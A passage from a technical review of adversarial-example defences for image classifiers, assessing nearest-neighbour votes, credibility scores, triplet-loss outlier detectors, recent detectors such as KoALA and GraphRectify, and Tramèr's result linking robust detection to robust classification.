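The re-test did not include CIFAR-10, so it doesn't directly refute the norm of 2.30 there. (The MNIST vote has the same norm under the new attack.) But it removes the reason to trust that figure, because the attack used to measure it overestimated the norm for every neighbour classifier in the re-test. On MNIST, the new attack reduced the norm for the single-layer vote on adversarially trained features by 22%. The same reduction on CIFAR-10 would leave a norm of 1.80, and the largest reduction for any method, 37%, would leave 1.44, both above the network's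 1.24. The new attack would have to find perturbations 46% smaller to remove the advantage. These calculations are rough, since the old attack could have been much further from the best possible one on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Evidence from other CIFAR-10 networks makes a large advantage less likely. Park and colleagues attacked the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD, then classified the attacked images by their single nearest neighbour. This was 47.82% accurate, compared with 49.18% for the network itself. Mao and colleagues classified attacked images by a vote among 50 neighbours, which was 47.46% accurate after plain adversarial training and 51.74% with their triplet loss. Their networks' own accuracies under PGD were similar, at 45.72–49.79% after plain adversarial training and 51.59–53.87% with the triplet loss, depending on the number of steps.

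Neither group describes an attack on the neighbour search, so these figures are upper bounds on the vote's accuracy against an informed attacker. Even under attacks that weren't designed to fool it, the vote showed no clear advantage over the network. If it were much more robust, it should have recovered the right label for many of the images that fooled the network. The comparison with Sitawarin and Wagner's results isn't exact, because they measured the L2 norm and these tests limited the L∞ norm.

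## Detecting attacks from the labels of neighbours

If an image's nearest neighbours have conflicting labels or are unusually far away, a system can reject the image or pass it to a person. This can be useful even when the neighbour search can't recover an attacked image's true label.

Detection therefore requires something different of the features than classification does. To classify an attacked image correctly, the features must keep it closest to its own class, but to detect it, they only need to place it where clean images rarely land. Suppose an attack moves a picture of a truck so that 40 of its 75 nearest neighbours are ships and 35 are trucks. A neighbour vote gives the wrong label, but a detector that flags any image with fewer than 70 matching neighbours catches the attack. If nearly all the neighbours were ships, as tends to happen with attacked images in the last layer of an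 ordinary network, both the vote and the detector would fail.

Clean images can also have neighbours with different labels, so a stricter detector rejects more of them. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the share of clean images that the detector rejects.

### Credibility in mixed networks

Frosst and colleagues tested whether mixing the classes in hidden layers makes the credibility scores of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors more informative. These scores measure how well the neighbours' labels across all layers support a prediction. They compared networks trained with cross-entropy alone to networks trained with both cross-entropy and the reward for mixing, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

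They attacked each network with FGSM and with 1,000 steps of BIM, using perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.5 of the pixel range, and plotted average credibility against accuracy for each limit. If every correct prediction had a credibility of 1 and every wrong one a credibility of 0, average credibility would equal accuracy and the points would lie on a diagonal line. Neither kind of network achieved this, but credibility followed accuracy more closely in the mixed networks. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the plots come without correlation coefficients and the SVHN curves average only two runs.

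The advantage also held for BIM examples transferred from other networks, whether or not those networks were trained with the reward for mixing. Testing on transferred examples is a useful check for gradient masking.

Maximising the triplet loss in the hidden layers did not make credibility track accuracy any better than in an ordinary network on MNIST under FGSM, and the plot suggests credibility tracked it less well. Maximising this loss pulls points together, so the benefit of the soft nearest-neighbour loss may come as much from spreading the features out as from mixing the classes. Papernot and Frosst also report that mixing the classes improved the neighbour search more than separating them did.

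Each point in these plots is an average, so they give only limited evidence that credibility can be used to detect attacks. Suppose an attack fools a network on half the images, and every image has a credibility of 0.5. The point lies on the diagonal, but no threshold could separate the right predictions from the wrong ones. The plots show that credibility falls as attacks get stronger, but not how many attacked images a detector would catch for a given number of clean images wrongly flagged.

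The largest perturbations are also unrealistic, since a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. Most importantly, the white-box attacks targeted the network's output and were not designed to find neighbours that agreed on the wrong label.

### Transfer and unfamiliar images

Attacks built on a mixed network also transferred poorly to Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on an ordinary network, where Frosst and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on all three datasets.

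They explained this by comparing the gradients that FGSM uses in two networks when targeting the same class. They plotted these gradients with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and keeps close neighbours together where possible. The gradients of two ordinary networks formed shared clusters, but those of two mixed networks did not. An attack that raises the loss in one mixed network may therefore have little effect on the loss in another.

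Weak transfer helps only against an attacker who cannot get the model. It may also be the result of a poor attack on the mixed network. Attacks transferred from ordinary networks avoid this problem, and mixed networks resisted those better too.

Frosst and colleagues also used t-SNE to show how networks represent images unlike their training data. They gave CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on the house numbers of SVHN. The photographs lay close to the digits in the ordinary network's logits but formed a separate cluster in the mixed network's logits. Networks trained on MNIST gave a similar result for notMNIST, a set of letters in computer typefaces. Mixing also separated attacked images from clean ones in the first hidden layer of a Fashion-MNIST network.

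A t-SNE map can suggest where to look, but it distorts distances, and a visible gap does not show how often attacks would be detected. It is also unclear how much room there was for improvement. Papernot and Frosst found that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on an ordinary network already gave low credibility to all the notMNIST images, and consistently low credibility to CIFAR-10 images shown to an SVHN network. The ordinary network's own confidence was often high for the same images, so most of the benefit may come from the neighbour search, regardless of how the network was trained.

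### An attacker who needs high credibility

Papernot and Frosst argue that to defeat Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an attacker must both fool the neighbour vote and give the wrong label high credibility, because the system can reject predictions with low credibility. They raised this objection to the 2019 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner, whose adversarial examples mostly had low credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) tested the harder task on a normally trained MNIST network. The system looked up 75 neighbours in each of four layers, 300 in total. They ran their stronger attack on 100 test images and kept a perturbed image only if enough of its neighbours came from the wrong class.

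| What the attacker needs | Credibility | Mean perturbation norm (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | usually very low | 1.75 |
| About 98% of neighbours from the wrong class | at least 0.275 | 3.39 |
| All neighbours from the wrong class | 1 | 4.03 |

Perturbations of the two larger sizes are clearly visible and contain recognisable parts of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility may be a good way to filter out L2 attacks on MNIST. They warned that a better attack, or a better choice of the training images it moves inputs towards, might prove this wrong.

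A better attack probably exists, because the objective pulls the image towards a limited group of wrong-class training images only until they are close enough to win the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner changed which results the attack kept but not this objective, so it still does not directly reward replacing the last few neighbours with wrong-class ones. In Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the attack also chose the group using the first layer's features and kept the same group for every later layer.

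The table's criterion for a successful attack is also stricter than a practical detector's would be. Credibility is a rank among clean calibration images, so roughly a quarter of clean images score 0.275 or less. A defender who will reject only 5% of clean images has to accept almost anything that scores above 0.05. An attacker can reach that score with more dissenting neighbours, so the relevant norm is probably between 1.75 and 3.39.

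Sitawarin and Wagner did not repeat the test on a network trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss. The improvement in credibility that Frosst and colleagues found has therefore not been tested against an attacker who tries to raise credibility, and the narrower margins in a mixed network could make such an attack easier.

### Outliers after triplet training

Mao and colleagues added a triplet loss to adversarial training to pull attacked images back towards their own class. They reasoned that attacks that still succeed should end up at the edge of the wrong class, where a detector can treat them as outliers.

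Mao and colleagues' detector fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It assigns an image to the class whose Gaussian gives the image's features the highest density, and rejects the image if that density is below a threshold. They fitted the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then tested it on 10,000 of each. The attacked test images had larger perturbations than those used for fitting.

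The measure of detection was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The triplet loss raised the AUC by up to 3.69% on MNIST, 6.45% on CIFAR-10 and 1.37% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with other adversarially trained networks.

Another of their measurements helps explain the differences between datasets. For attacked images that the network misclassified, they divided the average distance to clean images of the wrong class by the average distance among those clean images. A higher ratio means the attacked images stand out more.

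| Dataset | L∞ limit | Adversarial training alone | With triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.308 | 1.847 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.053 | 1.093 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25/255 | 1.007 | 1.390 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25/255 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

On Tiny ImageNet, attacked images lay slightly closer to the wrong class's images than those images lay to each other, so they were hard to detect as outliers. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss made a large difference at a perturbation limit of 25/255 but hardly any at the usual limit of 8/255. Mao and colleagues ran their detection test at 25/255, so the 6.45% gain they found probably overstates the loss's benefit at the usual limit.

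The attacks again targeted only the classifier. A Gaussian density changes smoothly with the features, so an attacker could easily add it to the attack's objective and move an input's features towards the middle of the wrong class.

### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Recent detectors still look for disagreement inside the network, but many of them replace stored training images with something that needs fewer resources. Sun and colleagues, for example, compare images with class centres. They leave out the last layers when flagging images, because collapse there makes attacked images look too much like ordinary members of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, under AutoPGD at 8/255, they report detection figures of 80.28% for a ResNet-20 and 82.8% for a ResNet-18.

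In Sun and colleagues' full system, the unchanged network labels the images that the detector does not flag. The system's clean accuracy on ResNet-20 is about nine percentage points below the network's, so the detector must flag at least that share of clean images. Sun and colleagues did not attack the detector.

In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) train the features for the detector, using only clean images. Their system finds the nearest class centre by two measures and flags the image if the results differ. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to small changes spread over many features. The other counts the features that differ from the centre by more than a set fraction of the average difference, so it is sensitive to large changes in a few features. Training moves each image's features closer to their own class centre by both measures and further from the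 other centres.

They prove that under certain conditions no attack can make both measures choose the same wrong centre. The conditions limit how far the features can move, both overall and individually, but training on clean images does not ensure that small changes to the pixels keep the features within those limits. Like the guarantee for the prototype conformity loss, the proof therefore does not establish how sensitive the network is to such changes.

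The best version adds ten features that encode the class. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255, it caught 97% of attacked images, and 96% of the images it flagged were attacks. In a separate comparison limited to images that the detector had accepted before the attack, it caught 69% to 74%. Li and Shoukry describe the attacks as standard PGD, FGSM and C&W. An attacker who knew the rule would look for a perturbation that makes both measures agree on a wrong class.

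A detector can catch most attacked images without classifying them well. On Tiny ImageNet, a version with three measures caught 94% of attacked images, largely because the attack made each measure's predicted class almost random. It also flagged about 44% of clean images, a rate calculated from its published precision and recall.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) detect attacks without using neighbours or class centres, partly to save computation. They note that BEYOND, a 2024 detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, needs an extra network with 11.91 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects.

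One experiment measured how much each layer amplifies the difference between an image and its altered copy. At least one layer amplified the difference beyond a limit set from harmless alterations in 87.5% of attacked images, but in only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked images, the largest increase at a single layer accounted for 70% of the total amplification on average. These results support the premise of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors that an attacked image's neighbours have different labels in early and late layers, and suggest that the change is often abrupt.

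A detector does not have the clean version of an attacked image, so Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean data to reconstruct earlier features from the final ones. Large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. They combine a score based on these errors with a measure of how much the prediction changes under learned image transformations. They study adaptive attacks as well as standard ones, which matters because an informed attacker could try to spread the change evenly over the layers.

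Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, give figures for an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. They train a detector on features from four layers, using clean and PGD-attacked images, and adapt it when a new classifier replaces the old one. The attack maximises

*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) − *D*(*x* + δ)

where *L* is the classifier's loss and *D* is the detector's loss for the answer "clean". Lowering *D* makes the attacked image look clean. At 8/255, averaged over three datasets and several settings, these attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to about 9%, while the detector kept an AUC of 0.877. With a fixed threshold, it gave the right answer for 70.8% of images.

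Attacking the classifier and detector together is a much more relevant test than attacking the classifier alone, but this attack was probably not close to the strongest possible. The detector's AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM, 0.874 against 20 steps of PGD, 0.885 against a 40-step attack and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. The one-step attack evaded the detector best, which is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. One likely cause is that the attack's objective gives fixed, equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, so extra steps can make the wrong label more confident even if they also make the image easier to detect.

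### What a robust detector would imply

A detection claim can also be judged without building an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε of it.

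The new classifier works in two steps.

1. Run the detector on the input, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The clean image then lies within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted input. By the triangle inequality, everything in the search range lies within ε of the clean image. The detector gives the correct label to every input it accepts there, so the new classifier is correct whichever accepted input it finds. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

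Searching every nearby input is far too slow for a deep network, so this is not a practical defence, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that the known limits on robust classification come mainly from a shortage of data, and that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation in this way. Readers should therefore be as sceptical of a detection result that implies a record-breaking classifier as they would be of a direct claim to have built one.

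For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. Certified results, which a weak attack cannot inflate, fit the theorem closely. One certified detector came within 3% of the error rate implied by the best certified classifier.

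The same test casts doubt on the figures for KoALA. Its network labels 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the lower set of detection rates starts at 69%. If those rates held against every attack at 2/255, they would imply a classifier with roughly 60% robust accuracy at 1/255, even though its features were trained only on clean images. Gupta and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

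The credibility result on MNIST is less surprising by this standard. Half of 3.39 is about 1.70, well below the mean norm of 2.83 for the adversarially trained network in the same experiments, so the result does not imply a breakthrough in classification. The comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns a fixed limit rather than an average.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input for which the classifier gives a different label to some other input within ε/2. Adversarial training can therefore also produce a detector, at least in principle. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, which would give a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255. That detector might also reject or mislabel almost a quarter of clean images.
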